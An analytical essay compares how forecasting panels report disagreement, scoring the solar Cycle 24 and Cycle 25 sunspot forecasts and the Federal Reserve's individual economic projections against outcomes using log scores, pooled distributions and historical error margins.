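The median was much more sensitive to a single vote than the pool was. If one small-cycle voter had switched, the median would have jumped from 90 to 140 and its error from 8 to 58, while the pool's log score would have fallen only from −4.15 to −4.33. If the twelfth member had voted for the large cycle, the tie would have put the median at 115, the historical average. Using the confidence-weighted count of 5.8 to 5.2 also barely changes the pool's score, which is −4.18 instead of −4.15. A 6–5 vote is very weak evidence of which side is right, and the pool is the only summary in the table that reflects this while keeping both camps' figures.

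The mean of the votes is 113, which no camp forecast. The single bell curve centered on 113 peaks where the pooled forecast dips, and it gave the actual outcome half as much density as the pool did. About 70% of the curve's variance comes from the gap between the camps. Someone who saw only "113 ± 29" would think the panel expected an average cycle but was unsure.

These results do not depend much on how one interprets the margins. If ±10 and ±20 were 95% ranges, the pool would score −4.45 and the equivalent single curve −4.88. But if the cycle had peaked at 113, the single curve would have scored well and the pool poorly.

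### The hundred other forecasts

The panel's two figures were among many forecasts for Cycle 24. Pesnell (2016), in *Predictions of Solar Cycle 24*, collected 105 forecasts with an average of 106 ± 31. The outcome was about 80 in annual averages. The forecasts in his 2008 compilation were almost normally distributed around the average of all previous cycles. Petrovay finds that forecasts made at or before a minimum generally have much the same spread as past cycles, so as a group they add little information to the historical average.

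Nandy (2020), in *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions*, repeated the exercise on the Version 2 scale. The forecasts averaged 165 ± 43, and the outcome, 113 by his measure, fell below that range. He objects that an average of forecasts from unrelated methods has no physical meaning, and writes that any panel forecasting solar cycles should keep this in mind. He accepts that the mean and spread are useful for seeing whether methods agree more in one cycle than in another.

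The objection is strong against the figure of 113 from the panel's vote. If the Sun's memory lasts one cycle, the peak should be near 90, and if it lasts two or three, near 140. No theory under consideration gives 113. The objection is weaker against the pool, because each of the pool's peaks belongs to a theory and its weights describe how the members are divided, so it does not predict that the Sun will do something in between. Someone who shares Nandy's view could still object that a vote is a poor way to weigh theories, and the one-vote margin makes that hard to dispute.

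Karak compares a mean Cycle 24 forecast of 105.9 with an outcome of 113.3, but the two figures appear to be on different scales. The mismatch makes the field look almost right on average. The outcome is a Version 2 figure, while the mean is nearly identical to Pesnell's Version 1 mean. Karak's conclusion that forecasters expected a strong cycle also makes sense only if the mean is on the Version 1 scale.

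Pesnell's 2020 review sorts the forecasts by method, and the differences between the groups are more useful than the overall average. Climatological methods, which rely on the statistics of past cycles, produced both the highest and the lowest forecasts. The six neural network forecasts varied widely. Four forecasts based on recent cycles, from only two authors, agreed closely and were all well above the outcome.

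Polar-field forecasts were the only group that clearly improved on a reference forecast, but the panel's 2007 list includes only two taken directly from the strength of the polar field, Schatten's 80 ± 30 and Svalgaard's 70 ± 2. Both correctly predicted a small cycle, but their margins were poor. Schatten missed by 2 but scores only −4.32, slightly worse than the pool, because the margin was so wide. Svalgaard missed by 12, six times the stated margin, and scores −19.3. The original version of that forecast, 75 ± 8, would have scored −3.4, better than anything in the table above, but Svalgaard's team narrowed it at the panel meeting. *Prediction of Solar Cycle 25* (2020) describes it as folly to believe the error bars on such forecasts, though it gives its own forecast an error bar of ±10.

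Scores by group show the success of the polar field more clearly than a list of the closest forecasts does. Of the eight forecasts that Biesecker lists as closest to 81.9, four came from spectral methods, which extrapolate regular rhythms in the old record, and two came from the polar field. Pesnell's collection had 24 spectral forecasts, so some were bound to land nearby, and their four places on the list are weak evidence for the method.

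Precursor methods as a class did not predict a small cycle. Of the 18 forecasts that Pesnell classed as precursors in his 2007 list, three fell between 70 and 100, and thirteen were at or above the historical average. Petrovay, writing in hindsight, describes a more uniform record, in which most precursor methods consistently indicated a peak of 70–100, with one geomagnetic method as the exception. A few precursors did point to a small cycle, but the panel had to work out which ones were right.

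### Whether two numbers helped anyone

Biesecker thought the split forecast was still useful. He told SpaceNews that it had removed "some of the wild speculation" about peaks as high as 185 and narrowed the range. But the two forecasts together ran from 80 to 160, and NOAA's press release put the normal range for a solar cycle at 75 to 155. A satellite operator who took only the outer limits learned almost nothing beyond what was already in the sunspot record. The useful information was that a peak near either of two values was more likely than one between them.

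Some users could act on the shape of the forecast distribution. Satellite makers size solar panels and shielding for the wear they expect, and an engineer at Lockheed Martin told *Solar Opposites* that they want neither too little nor too much. Suppose a designer plans for the 95th percentile, as NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had advised for Cycle 23. That percentile is about 106 in the majority forecast alone, about 165 in the pooled forecast and about 181 in the historical baseline. If the panel had published only its majority view, this designer would have planned for a cycle far smaller than the one that five of the eleven voters expected. Planning for 106 would have been enough, but nobody could have known that from a 6–5 vote.

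Space debris planners needed the lower number. A quiet Sun means less drag, so debris stays in orbit longer, and overestimating solar activity is the dangerous mistake. The highest forecast on Pesnell's list, 185, came from an article in the *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* that projected the last five cycles forward for a century. Debris planners who took the forecast of 90 seriously had a reason to test a much less favourable case. The mean of 113 would have served neither them nor the users who needed the higher number well.

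Neither figure helped much in predicting the worst storm, so the panel's split mattered little to a power company preparing for one. Biesecker stressed in 2009 that a weak cycle can still produce a severe storm, as a below-average cycle did in 1859. Cycle 24 had a very fast eruption in July 2012 and, in October 2014, the largest sunspot region since 1990.

The panel's 2007 statement gave two figures, and the vote favoured the smaller, but several accounts misreported the split. Scientific American's *Solar Forecast* presented it in 2007 as a "compromise prediction" of a cycle neither too active nor too inactive, which is close to the average cycle that the panel had ruled out. Two years later, *New Forecast Calls for Calmer Sun*, on Space.com, recalled that scientists had been predicting one of the strongest peaks in modern times. Nandy, a specialist, wrote in 2020 that the panel had declared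 early on that the cycle would be strong and then had to revise its forecast.

In *Update, or Lack Thereof, to the Solar Cycle 24 Prediction*, slides from the cycle's early years, Biesecker argued that it shouldn't matter whether the peak was 80 or 90, and suggested that future panels choose between small (90 or below), medium, and large (140 or above). These limits split the 23 cycles before Cycle 24 into groups of eight, seven and eight. They would have suited the 2007 vote badly, because the two camps' central figures were exactly 90 and 140, so about half of each camp's probability would have counted as medium. Taken literally, the pooled distribution gives a 28% chance of a small cycle, 50% of a medium one and 23% of a large one, although every panel member had voted against an average cycle.

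## Solar Cycle 25: a narrow consensus that missed

The Solar Cycle 25 panel returned to publishing a single forecast, a peak sunspot number of 115 ± 10 in July 2025. The smoothed sunspot number peaked at 160.9 in October 2024, according to *SC25 Tracking* (2021), a page that Belgium's Solar-Terrestrial Centre of Excellence (STCE) updates about every four months. The forecast was too low by 46, more than four times the panel's stated margin, and the peak came a month before the start of the panel's predicted window.

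A group of outside scientists had publicly disputed the forecast. Their first forecast, 233, was further from the outcome than the panel's. Their final forecast, 184, missed by half as much as the panel's, but they issued it almost three years after the panel's, when the cycle was well under way. All sunspot numbers here are on the Version 2 scale.

### From about 61 forecasts to one

Biesecker and Upton co-chaired the twelve-member panel. According to NOAA slides from 2019, the panel required forecasters to predict the date of the coming minimum and the size and timing of the next peak. Separate figures for the two hemispheres, the Sun's radio output and its flares were optional. Of the 61 or so forecasts the panel considered, roughly 12 each came from climatology, precursors, and spectral or statistical methods, about six from machine learning, and nine from physical models of the Sun.

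The panel narrowed the range of about 30 to 250 in two steps. NOAA's *Solar Cycle 25 Preliminary Forecast* (April 2019) put the peak between 95 and 130, sometime from 2023 to 2026. In December the panel settled on a peak of 115 in July 2025, give or take eight months. NOAA's announcement included the margin for the date but not the ±10 margin for the size, which is in the panel's slides.

The actual peak fell within the window forecast in April but outside the December window, which was a third as long. The Solar Cycle 25 Prediction Panel's slides do not explain what the members had learned between April and December that justified narrowing the window. They note that the number of spotless days, which usually peaks at solar minimum, had not yet begun to fall.

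NASA's *What Will Solar Cycle 25 Look Like?* describes how the panel reached agreement. Maria Weber, an astrophysicist on the panel, recalled that the scientists each wrote a prediction on a piece of paper, then debated. In the end "we all had to agree", she said, and members adjusted their estimates until people felt that the result reflected what they knew. NASA adds that these discussions sometimes get heated.

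The slides and announcements omit the figures on those pieces of paper. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether any member expected a cycle near 160, so there is no published minority view to score. But the Cycle 24 panel had published both sides of its split.

### Why the panel expected another weak cycle

The panel forecast a weak cycle mainly because the Sun's polar magnetic field was about as strong in 2019 as before Cycle 24, the weakest cycle in a century. According to the slides, long minima also tend to come before weak cycles. Two of the slides include the line "All indications point to a weak cycle!!!"

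The panel was working before the minimum, so it needed a forecast of the polar field as well. According to Upton and Hathaway (2023), in *Solar Cycle Precursors and the Outlook for Cycle 25*, the consensus relied largely on surface flux transport models, which start from a magnetic map of the Sun and simulate how the polar field will build up. Upton and Hathaway had published forecasts from such a model in 2016 and 2018, and both pointed to a repeat of Cycle 24. Cameron, another panel member, had co-written one that pointed to a slightly larger cycle. So at least two of the twelve members had already published forecasts close to the panel's, using the same kind of model. Agreement among such models mostly supports their estimate of the polar field and is not independent evidence for the size of the next peak.

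The models predicted the polar field fairly well, and the 2018 run matched the strength of the Sun's overall magnetic dipole later measured by satellites. The forecast went wrong when Upton and Hathaway converted field strength into a sunspot number, an error they attribute to calibration. They had scaled the satellite measurements to match those of the Wilcox Solar Observatory at the two previous minima, but by the 2019 minimum the Wilcox dipole was about 20% higher than the satellite value.

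This can't be the whole explanation, because raising 115 by 20% gives 138, still 23 short of the outcome. The Wilcox measurements, which need no conversion from satellite data, gave 120 ± 10 using the polar field and 114 ± 15 using the dipole. A more likely problem is that Upton and Hathaway had only three earlier cycles from which to work out how many sunspots a given polar field produces. Their ±10 reflects how much that ratio varied across those three cycles, which is a poor guide to how much it could vary in a fourth. A geomagnetic method with 13 cycles of data gave 132 ± 8, which was closer but still well below the outcome.

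### The terminator forecast

In *Overlapping Magnetic Activity Cycles and the Sunspot Number* (2020), McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues forecast a peak sunspot number of 233, which would have been among the five largest on record. McIntosh worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and none of the team was on the panel. They presented their forecast as a direct challenge to the consensus.

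In their theory, bands of magnetic field drift from about 55° latitude to the equator over about 19 years. This takes longer than a sunspot cycle, so bands from successive cycles overlap. Neighbouring bands have opposite polarity, and the team believes they partly cancel each other, which suppresses sunspots. The next cycle grows rapidly once the oldest bands meet at the equator and disappear, an event the team calls the terminator. The longer the time between terminators, the longer the overlap and the weaker the next cycle should be.

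The forecast follows these steps:

1. Take the monthly sunspot numbers since 1749, smooth them over 12 months and subtract the slow trend, measured over a 40-year window.
2. Apply a Hilbert transform, a mathematical operation that gives each month a phase, like the position of a clock hand. Set the phase to zero at the terminator of 2011. Each earlier return to zero marks another terminator.
3. Measure the gap in years between successive terminators, ΔT.
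4. Compare each gap with the peak of the cycle that followed. The best straight line is peak = 516 − 30.5 × ΔT. The correlation is −0.795, so the gap accounts for about 63% of the variation in peak size.
5. Put the latest gap into the equation.

In 2020 the team could not complete the last step because the next terminator had not happened yet. They extrapolated the phase and expected the terminator around May 2020. That made the gap about 9.3 years and the forecast 233, with a 68% range of 204 to 254 and a 95% range of 153 to 305. They called the forecast preliminary and warned that it would fall by about 10 for every three months the terminator was late.

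The terminator, the event that marks the end of the old cycle's magnetic activity, came 19 months later than the earlier forecast had assumed. McIntosh, Leamon and Egeland (2022), in *Deciphering Solar Magnetic Activity*, dated it to mid-December 2021, when small bright points in the Sun's atmosphere thinned out near the equator and multiplied at middle latitudes. The later date made the gap between terminators 10.85 years and lowered the forecast peak sunspot number from 233 to 184, with a margin of 17 at 68% confidence and 63 at 95%. The equation was the same, so the whole revision came from the date.

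The method's main weakness is that it depends on the date of the terminator. The terminator came two years after solar minimum, so a forecaster must either wait until the cycle is well under way or guess the date, and the team's guess was off by four times its stated margin. Recognising the terminator also takes judgement. The team describes false starts in November 2020 and mid-2021, and if it had accepted the first as the real terminator, the equation would have given about 218.

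The physics is also in dispute. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that most solar physicists think magnetic fields inside the Sun are too weak to affect each other at a distance. In 2021, Booth published a critique of the Hilbert transform step, and the team replied.

The final forecast was also less distinctive than the first. The equation gives about 191 for a typical gap of 10.64 years, and the actual gap was close to typical, so the method predicted a nearly average cycle.

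### Four years without an update

The panel had no arrangement for updating its forecast, but this didn't look like a problem in September 2020. The Watchers' *SC25 Prediction Panel announces the start of a new solar cycle* (2020) quotes Biesecker describing the rise in activity as steady but slow, and treating its speed as a sign of the cycle's strength. By May 2022 the Sun had 97 sunspots against an official forecast of 37, according to Space.com's *Why solar weather forecast doesn't work*. Solar activity was then following McIntosh's higher forecast, but he was still cautious, telling the site that "the sun sometimes does weird things."

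*Doing Battle with the Sun* (2024), which describes how the satellite company Capella coped with unexpectedly high drag, reports that the satellite-tracking service CelesTrak used the panel's forecast until 26 May 2023 and then switched to one from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. NASA's own software for assessing space debris used the panel's forecast, apparently leaning towards its lower edge. A low forecast is cautious for debris planners, because it implies that debris will stay in orbit longer, but it is dangerous for a company trying to keep satellites in low orbit, because it leads the company to underestimate drag.

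The mistake was larger than the sunspot number suggests. Engineers use the Sun's radio output to estimate satellite drag, and STCE's smoothed measure of that output peaked slightly higher than in Cycle 23, which had a much higher sunspot number. Assuming a repeat of Cycle 24, STCE had also expected 1,075 class M (medium) flares and 76 class X (the strongest) over the whole cycle. By the end of September 2026 there had been 1,982 class M flares and 107 class X.

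NOAA replaced the forecast on 25 October 2023. The National Weather Service's *New experimental forecast will provide more accurate predictions, updated monthly* (2023) predicted a peak of between 137 and 173, occurring between January and October 2024. It quoted Mark Miesch, who led the work, as saying that the 2019 forecast was no longer reliable enough for customers who plan years ahead. The actual peak fell within both new ranges, though it came in October 2024, the last month of the predicted window.

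Miesch kept the curve that the panel had used and refitted it to the new data:

R(t) = A(t − t₀)³ / (exp[(t − t₀)²/b²] − c)

R is the sunspot number, A sets the cycle's size and t₀ its start. c is fixed at 0.42, and b depends on A so that larger cycles rise faster. Only A and t₀ are free, so a few years of data are enough to estimate the rest of the cycle. Miesch then averages the result with a fit that leaves out the latest nine months, which stops a sudden burst of activity from distorting the estimate.

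Miesch set the margin by testing the method on Cycles 6 to 24, measuring how far off its forecast for each cycle would have been at the same stage. The published range covers the middle half of those errors. This is better than choosing a margin by discussion, because it is based on how wrong the method has been before.

NOAA could have published a fit sooner. Miesch regards fits made before December 2021 as unreliable, and the May 2022 fit would have given a peak of 184. The results were stable from December 2022, ten months before NOAA published a fit.

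Updating a forecast doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. About 40 months into the cycle, Upton and Hathaway fitted the same type of curve with different constants and got 135 ± 10. They wrote that the figure was unlikely to change by more than 10%, but the actual peak was 19% higher. Combining the fit with magnetic precursors gave 134 ± 8, slightly worse. In their 2023 slides, *The Solar Cycle 25 Prediction, Progress, and Prospects*, they still described the cycle as larger than the panel had predicted "but not significantly so". The smoothed number reached 125.3 in June 2023, dipped, and later climbed again as the southern hemisphere became more active. Even in 2024, SIDC was forecasting a peak of 138 to 161, and the outcome was at the very top of that range.

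The panel may have changed its predicted date for the solar peak, though not the predicted size. STCE plots the panel's curve with the peak brought forward to August 2024 and attributes the change to a panel update, but the National Weather Service described the forecast as unchanged since 2019.

### Comparing a revised forecast with an unrevised one

Howell and McIntosh, in *Progress in the Revolution*, compared the team's final forecast with the panel's for each of the 32 months up to August 2024. The average error was 26.8 sunspots for the team and 45.3 for the panel. They also criticised the panel for not making its deliberations and methods public.

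Howell (2025) announced the result in *Comparison of McIntosh vs NASA/NOAA/ISED Cycle 25 forecasts*, a post to a mailing list for amateur radio researchers. David Themens, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, objected that forecasts of the same age should be compared. The team's forecast dated from 2022–23 and the panel's from 2019, so the team had seen years of data that the panel had not. Themens called the consensus "terrible" and had a good deal of confidence in the terminator method once the terminator had happened, but he thought conventional methods also did well by then.

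Howell, a statistician, replied that the comparison was standard in econometrics because it scored both forecasts over the same months. He also pointed out that they had used the panel's curve with the corrected start date, which helped the panel. In his view, the panel had known nothing about terminators, so giving the two sides equal information was unjustified and would produce a "rigged comparison".

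Howell's comparison shows that someone choosing between the two published curves in 2023 would have done better with the team's. But Themens is right that it can't show the terminator method is more skilful, because the panel's forecast was three years older. The team's advantage disappears when forecasts of similar age are compared. In 2019–20 the panel missed by 46 and the team by 72. In October 2023, according to Miesch, NASA's Marshall forecast was 137, which missed by 24, about as much as the team's 184. NOAA's new forecast missed by 7. The team's 184 was already a year old by then, which counts in the team's favour, but Miesch's simple curve, fitted to the data for May 2022, gives the same number.

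Leamon and McIntosh (2024) wrote that people respond to any successful cycle forecast with the complaint that "they just got lucky this time". They replied that the focus on the peak is a distraction, and that their method also predicts the shape of the cycle, which matters to spacecraft operators. Forecasts of the shape could in time provide more evidence, since a whole curve can be checked at more points than a single peak. The complaint still applies to the peak forecast until the method has predicted several cycles before they occur.

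### Scores

Each range in the table is treated as 68% of a bell curve, except NOAA's 2023 range, which covers 50%. The polar-field forecast is Pesnell's. The historical baseline is 179 ± 60. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Forecast | Issued | Range | Error | Outcome in range? | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, preliminary | April 2019 | 95–130 | −48 (from midpoint) | no | −7.6 |
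| Panel, final, 115 | December 2019 | 105–125 | −46 | no | −13.8 |
| Pesnell, 125 | 2020 | 85–165 | −36 | yes | −5.0 |
| Terminator, first, 233 | 2020 | 204–254 | +72 | no | −8.3 |
| Terminator, final, 184 | 2022 | 167–201 | +23 | no | −4.7 |
| Upton and Hathaway, 135 | 2023 | 125–145 | −26 | no | −6.6 |
| NOAA revision, 154 | October 2023 | 137–173 | −7 | yes | −4.2 |
| Historical baseline, 179 | any time | 119–239 | +18 | yes | −5.1 |

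The historical average came closer than any forecast in the table except NOAA's revision, which had almost four years of data from the new cycle. On the log score, the final terminator forecast did slightly better than the historical average because its range was narrower.

The panel's central figure was typical of the field. The mean of the more than 130 Cycle 25 forecasts in Karak's review was 132, which was 29 too low. Almost all the forecasts made from 2015 to 2021 were too low. Forecasts improved only after 2022, once the cycle was clearly growing, and some methods were still far off in 2024. Machine learning methods also did poorly. Karak found that the forecasts were spread almost as widely as those for Cycle 24, and calls this lack of progress "pretty frustrating".

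The only forecasts that were not too low came from 2006 and 2007. They were made before Cycle 24 began, which was too early to contain real information about Cycle 25 if Karak is right about the Sun's short memory, so they were probably right by luck.

Foxon (2025), in *Solar Cycles*, likewise found that the historical average was more accurate than most of the more than 100 forecasts, which ranged from 50 to 233. Foxon suggests that forecasters expected a weak cycle because the last one had been weak, just as they had overestimated Cycle 24 after three strong cycles. The 1996 panel had made a similar mistake with Cycle 23.

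Some of the outside dissent was on the low side. *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation* (2025) describes a model that the panel considered, an early version of which gave 92 ± 10. If the Sun had stayed quiet, people might now be asking why the panel had not followed that forecast.

### A margin of ten

The panel's narrow range was a bigger mistake than its central figure. With the same central figure and a margin of ±40, the panel would have scored −5.3, close to the historical baseline, instead of −13.8. If ±10 was a 68% range on a normal distribution, the panel gave a peak of 161 or more about a two-in-a-million chance, which any member would probably have rejected as too low.

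The panel had better evidence that its margin was too small than the spread of submissions, which does not show this on its own. On the old, smaller scale, earlier panels had missed Cycles 22 and 23 by about 40, and the two Cycle 24 camps had been 50 apart. Even polar-field forecasts typically missed by about 25 on the new scale. If the panel had set its margin from any of these records, it would have published at least ±25.

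The slides don't explain where the ±10 came from. It may have measured how closely the members agreed after debating. Miesch's forecast page calls it a "range of uncertainty", but Weber's description of members adjusting their estimates until everyone could accept the result is more consistent with a measure of agreement. Such discussion brings estimates closer together whether or not anyone has learned more about the Sun. If the panel then treats the remaining spread as its margin of error, compromise makes the forecast look more certain.

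Upton compared the panel's work to hurricane forecasting, in which meteorologists look at several models' predicted storm paths and don't put too much faith in any one. A panel that fully followed this example would also publish the range of forecasts from its individual models.

### The next panel

As of December 2026, NOAA and NASA do not appear to have announced a panel for Cycle 26. If Cycle 25 lasts the average 11 years, the next minimum will come around the end of 2030, so it is still early for a polar-field forecast. McIntosh and colleagues expect the next terminator in late 2032 if the gap between terminators is of average length, so their method could not give a firm forecast until then.

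Researchers have already started forecasting Cycle 26, and Foxon cites a forecast published in 2024. Chapman, who co-wrote the 2020 terminator forecast, has since found a link between the Sun's quiet period in one cycle and the active period of the next. Koberlein (2026), in *To Understand The Solar Cycle, Notice How The Sun Sleeps*, writes that the real test will be the maximum of Cycle 26, in the 2030s.

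## The Federal Reserve's individual projections

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, publishes its policymakers' individual forecasts instead of a consensus. Four times a year, up to 19 people each submit projections of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, which the Fed releases without names. Readers can see immediately where the forecasts disagree. Among the solar panels, only the one for Cycle 24 came close to making disagreement this visible.

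Publishing individual projections did not help in the Fed's largest recent forecasting error. In December 2020 and June 2021, its policymakers projected that inflation in 2022 would be near 2% and that interest rates would end that year close to zero. Inflation was about 5.5%, and the rate ended the year above 4%. Even the highest submissions were far too low, so there was no accurate minority to listen to. In June 2026, by contrast, the individual projections showed an even split over whether to raise rates, although the vote at that meeting was unanimous.

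### What the Fed publishes

The 19 are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. They all attend the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, but only 12 of them vote at any one time. The Fed calls the quarterly release the Summary of Economic Projections. The Federal Reserve's guide to it describes several ways of presenting the same submissions:

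- The median is the middle projection, or the average of the two middle ones if the number is even.
- The central tendency is the range that remains after the Fed drops the three highest and three lowest projections.
- The range runs from the lowest projection to the highest.
- The dot plot has one dot per person for the interest rate at the end of each year, rounded to the nearest eighth of a percentage point.

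When 18 people submit projections, the central tendency leaves out a third of them. If three members all expected very high inflation, it would exclude their projections. The range would show that at least one person held such a view, but not how many did. The dot plot shows how many people gave each projection for interest rates, and the bar charts show this for the other variables.

Policymakers submit single figures, not probabilities. They also state whether they are more or less uncertain than was usual over the past 20 years, and whether the risks are weighted to the upside or downside. Anyone building a pooled distribution from these answers has to assume a margin of error for each person.

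### Why a dot is not a plain forecast

Each participant assumes that the Fed will follow the policy they think best. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) defines this "appropriate monetary policy" as the path most likely to meet the goals of maximum employment and stable prices, as that participant interprets them. A dot therefore shows where a participant thinks the interest rate should be if the economy develops as they expect, which may differ from where they think the committee will set it.

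This makes the projections hard to compare. Two policymakers with the same view of the economy can submit different inflation figures because one favors higher rates and assumes they will lower inflation. For distant years, nearly everyone projects inflation close to the Fed's 2% target, because they would not consider a policy appropriate if it failed to reach that target.

Unlike the Cycle 24 panel, which could not affect solar activity, the committee also influences what it forecasts. A Fed policymaker who projects higher rates can turn out to be right by persuading colleagues to raise them.

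Some economists think that policymakers shade their forecasts to win others over. Banternghansa and McCracken (2009), in *Forecast Disagreement Among FOMC Members*, cite an argument by Ellison and Sargent that the forecasts are partly a tool of persuasion. A policymaker who wants tighter policy has a reason to submit a high inflation forecast, whatever they privately expect. Scoring such forecasts for accuracy is still useful to outsiders who rely on them, but a bad score need not mean that the policymaker misread the economy.

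### The 2021–22 inflation miss

The table compares two sets of projections with the actual outcomes. Inflation is the rise in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the Fed's preferred measure, from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. The outcomes are the first official estimates, which later revisions raised slightly. The interest rate is the midpoint of the Fed's target range. Errors are the number of percentage points by which the projections fell short.

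| Submitted | Variable | Median | Range | Outcome | Median's error | Highest submission's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Inflation, 2021 | 1.8 | 1.2–2.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| December 2020 | Inflation, 2022 | 1.9 | 1.5–2.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| December 2020 | Rate, end of 2022 | 0.125 | 0.125–0.375 | 4.375 | 4.25 | 4.0 |
| June 2021 | Inflation, 2021 | 3.4 | 3.0–3.9 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
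| June 2021 | Inflation, 2022 | 2.1 | 1.6–2.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| June 2021 | Rate, end of 2022 | 0.125 | 0.125–0.625 | 4.375 | 4.25 | 3.75 |

Every outcome fell far outside the range of projections. In June 2021 policymakers knew that prices were rising fast and had almost doubled their median inflation projection for that year. But they expected high inflation to pass, and their highest projection for 2022 was 2.5%.

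In December 2020, one of 17 Federal Reserve officials projected a rise in interest rates by the end of 2022. By June 2021, seven of 18 did, including two who projected two rises. A tally of rises and holds would count the seven as correct, but even the highest projections were only half a percentage point closer to the actual rate than the median, which was 4.25 points too low. That reduced the error by about 12%. A bank or a home buyer planning for 2022 would have been almost as badly prepared with the highest projection as with the median.

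The policymakers had doubts that did not appear in their figures. According to the minutes of the June 2021 meeting, a substantial majority thought the risks to their inflation projections were tilted upwards. This was the most useful warning the committee gave, but it had no effect on the median or the range because each person submitted only one central figure. If they had submitted probabilities, anyone could have checked how much weight they gave to inflation of 4% or 5%.

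US inflation on the same price index averaged a little over 3% a year between 1960 and 2020. For 2022, that average was closer to the outcome than any submission in either round. Officials at a central bank with a 2% target had little reason to use it in 2020, after two decades of inflation near or below 2%. The Cycle 23 panel had faced a similar choice and also preferred the recent part of the record to the whole.

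### A margin taken from past errors

The Fed bases the margin of error for its policymakers' projections on past forecasting errors, not on the spread of the projections. It takes the typical errors that private and government forecasters made over the previous 20 years and draws a band extending that far on either side of the median projection. Reifschneider and Tulip explain the method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017). They found that different forecasters are about equally accurate, and they expected the bands to contain roughly 70% of outcomes. For forecasts two years ahead, the margin was about 1 percentage point either way for inflation and about 2 for short-term interest rates.

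Bell curves centered on the December 2020 medians for 2022 score very differently with the two kinds of margin. If the standard deviation is half the range of submissions, the log score is about −53 for inflation and −577 for the interest rate. With the historical margins, the scores are −7.4 and −3.9. By those margins, an error as large as the one for the interest rate should happen about once in 60 forecasts. That is a bad miss, but a bank that had planned for the band and not just the median would at least have considered rates of 2% or more.

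Inflation was still 3.6 margins away from the median, which would be a one-in-6,000 event if errors followed a bell curve. But the 20 years from which the Fed drew its past errors included no burst of inflation. Past errors are a better guide than agreement among colleagues, but they can understate the risk of something that has not happened recently.

Pooling the members' views would not have solved this. If each dot gets its own bell curve with the historical margin of error, the curves nearly coincide, and their average is almost identical to a single curve around the median. Pooling helped the Cycle 24 panel because its two camps were 50 sunspots apart, but the Fed had no such camps in 2020.

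### Were the outliers better in the 1990s?

A single episode can't show whether the Fed's outliers are usually worth listening to. Longer records exist, but Banternghansa and McCracken describe a ten-year delay before the public can see who submitted each projection, so the June 2021 submissions would stay anonymous until 2031. Readers of today's dots therefore can't look up the record of whoever submitted the highest one. Researchers can do so only for earlier periods. *Dispersion of FOMC Policymakers* (2025), for instance, uses projections with identities attached.

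Banternghansa and McCracken had 358 sets of forecasts from 1992 to 1998, covering everyone on the committee except the chairman. Each set contained forecasts of unemployment, consumer prices, and total output both before and after adjusting for inflation, made 5, 10 or 17 months ahead. They measured how far each person's forecasts were from the group's on all four variables at once, adjusting for the variables' tendency to move together.

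Policymakers disagreed much less than private forecasters did. When the two groups were combined, the average distance from the centre was 1.27 for policymakers and 2.00 for members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The vice chairman was usually nearest the centre, and the St. Louis Fed was furthest away. The trimming rule removed the St. Louis forecast of nominal output 86% of the time, and every time at the 17-month horizon.

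The study then compared several ways of combining the forecasts with the trimmed mean, the average after dropping the three highest and three lowest figures. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the average of the six dropped figures was more accurate than the average of the figures the Fed kept. The gains in accuracy reached 10% and even 20% in some cases, and the losses were small.

This result probably doesn't show that the dissenters were right. The average of the three highest and three lowest forecasts is another estimate of the middle, in which high and low errors cancel out, so its accuracy is little evidence for any individual outlier. The squared errors of the St. Louis Fed, the most frequent outlier, were 1.6 to 2.6 times those of the trimmed mean for nominal output, although it often beat the trimmed mean on real growth and unemployment. The simple average of all the forecasts also did better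 than the trimmed mean in 9 of 12 comparisons. It seems more likely that trimming discarded useful information about which way the group leaned.

The evidence is limited. Each comparison rests on about seven forecasts, and Banternghansa and McCracken did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. If trimming made no difference, nine or more wins in 12 independent comparisons would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The probability is higher here because the comparisons overlap.

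Banternghansa and McCracken found clearer signs that some inflation forecasts had a purpose other than accuracy. Forecasts normally converge on the long-run average as they look further ahead, but policymakers disagreed more about inflation at longer horizons. At the 10- and 17-month horizons, inflation forecasts from presidents without a vote that year were also less accurate the further they were from the group's. Governors and voting presidents showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that non-voters may have submitted something like a worst case to influence those who could vote. That is a conjecture, but it gives a reason to discount an extreme forecast from someone who has no other way to affect the decision.

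Dissenting votes were a poor guide to who held unusual forecasts. Only seven of the 143 votes at the July meetings in the sample were dissents, and none of the February votes were. The dissenters' forecasts were mostly further from the centre than other voters', but the difference was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

### The median and the staff

The Fed's staff economists prepare their own forecasts, which stay private for about five years. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of staff and median projections from 2007 to 2017. For the year after the forecast, the two typically differed by about 0.2 percentage points for growth and inflation and 0.1 for unemployment.

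The differences were small, but the policymakers' median for inflation was higher than the staff's 75% of the time and lower in only two of 142 cases. In December 2015, for example, the policymakers' median for 2016 inflation was 1.6%, the staff forecast was 1.2%, and actual inflation was 1.7%. A pattern this regular does not look like random disagreement. It fits the idea that policymakers lean towards the risk they worry about most, but it may also come from the different interest rate paths that the two groups assume.

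Over the whole period, the staff's and policymakers' forecasts were almost equally accurate, and their errors were highly correlated. Treating the staff's agreement as independent support for the median would therefore have meant counting largely the same evidence twice, as with the similar magnetic models behind the Cycle 25 forecast.

Romer and Romer suggested in 2008 that the committee's forecasts would be more accurate if policymakers adopted the staff's. Banternghansa and McCracken object that this assumes both groups are trying to minimise the same errors. On the Brookings figures, the committee would have gained little accuracy by switching, and the public would no longer have seen the range of policymakers' opinions.

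### A median that nobody chose

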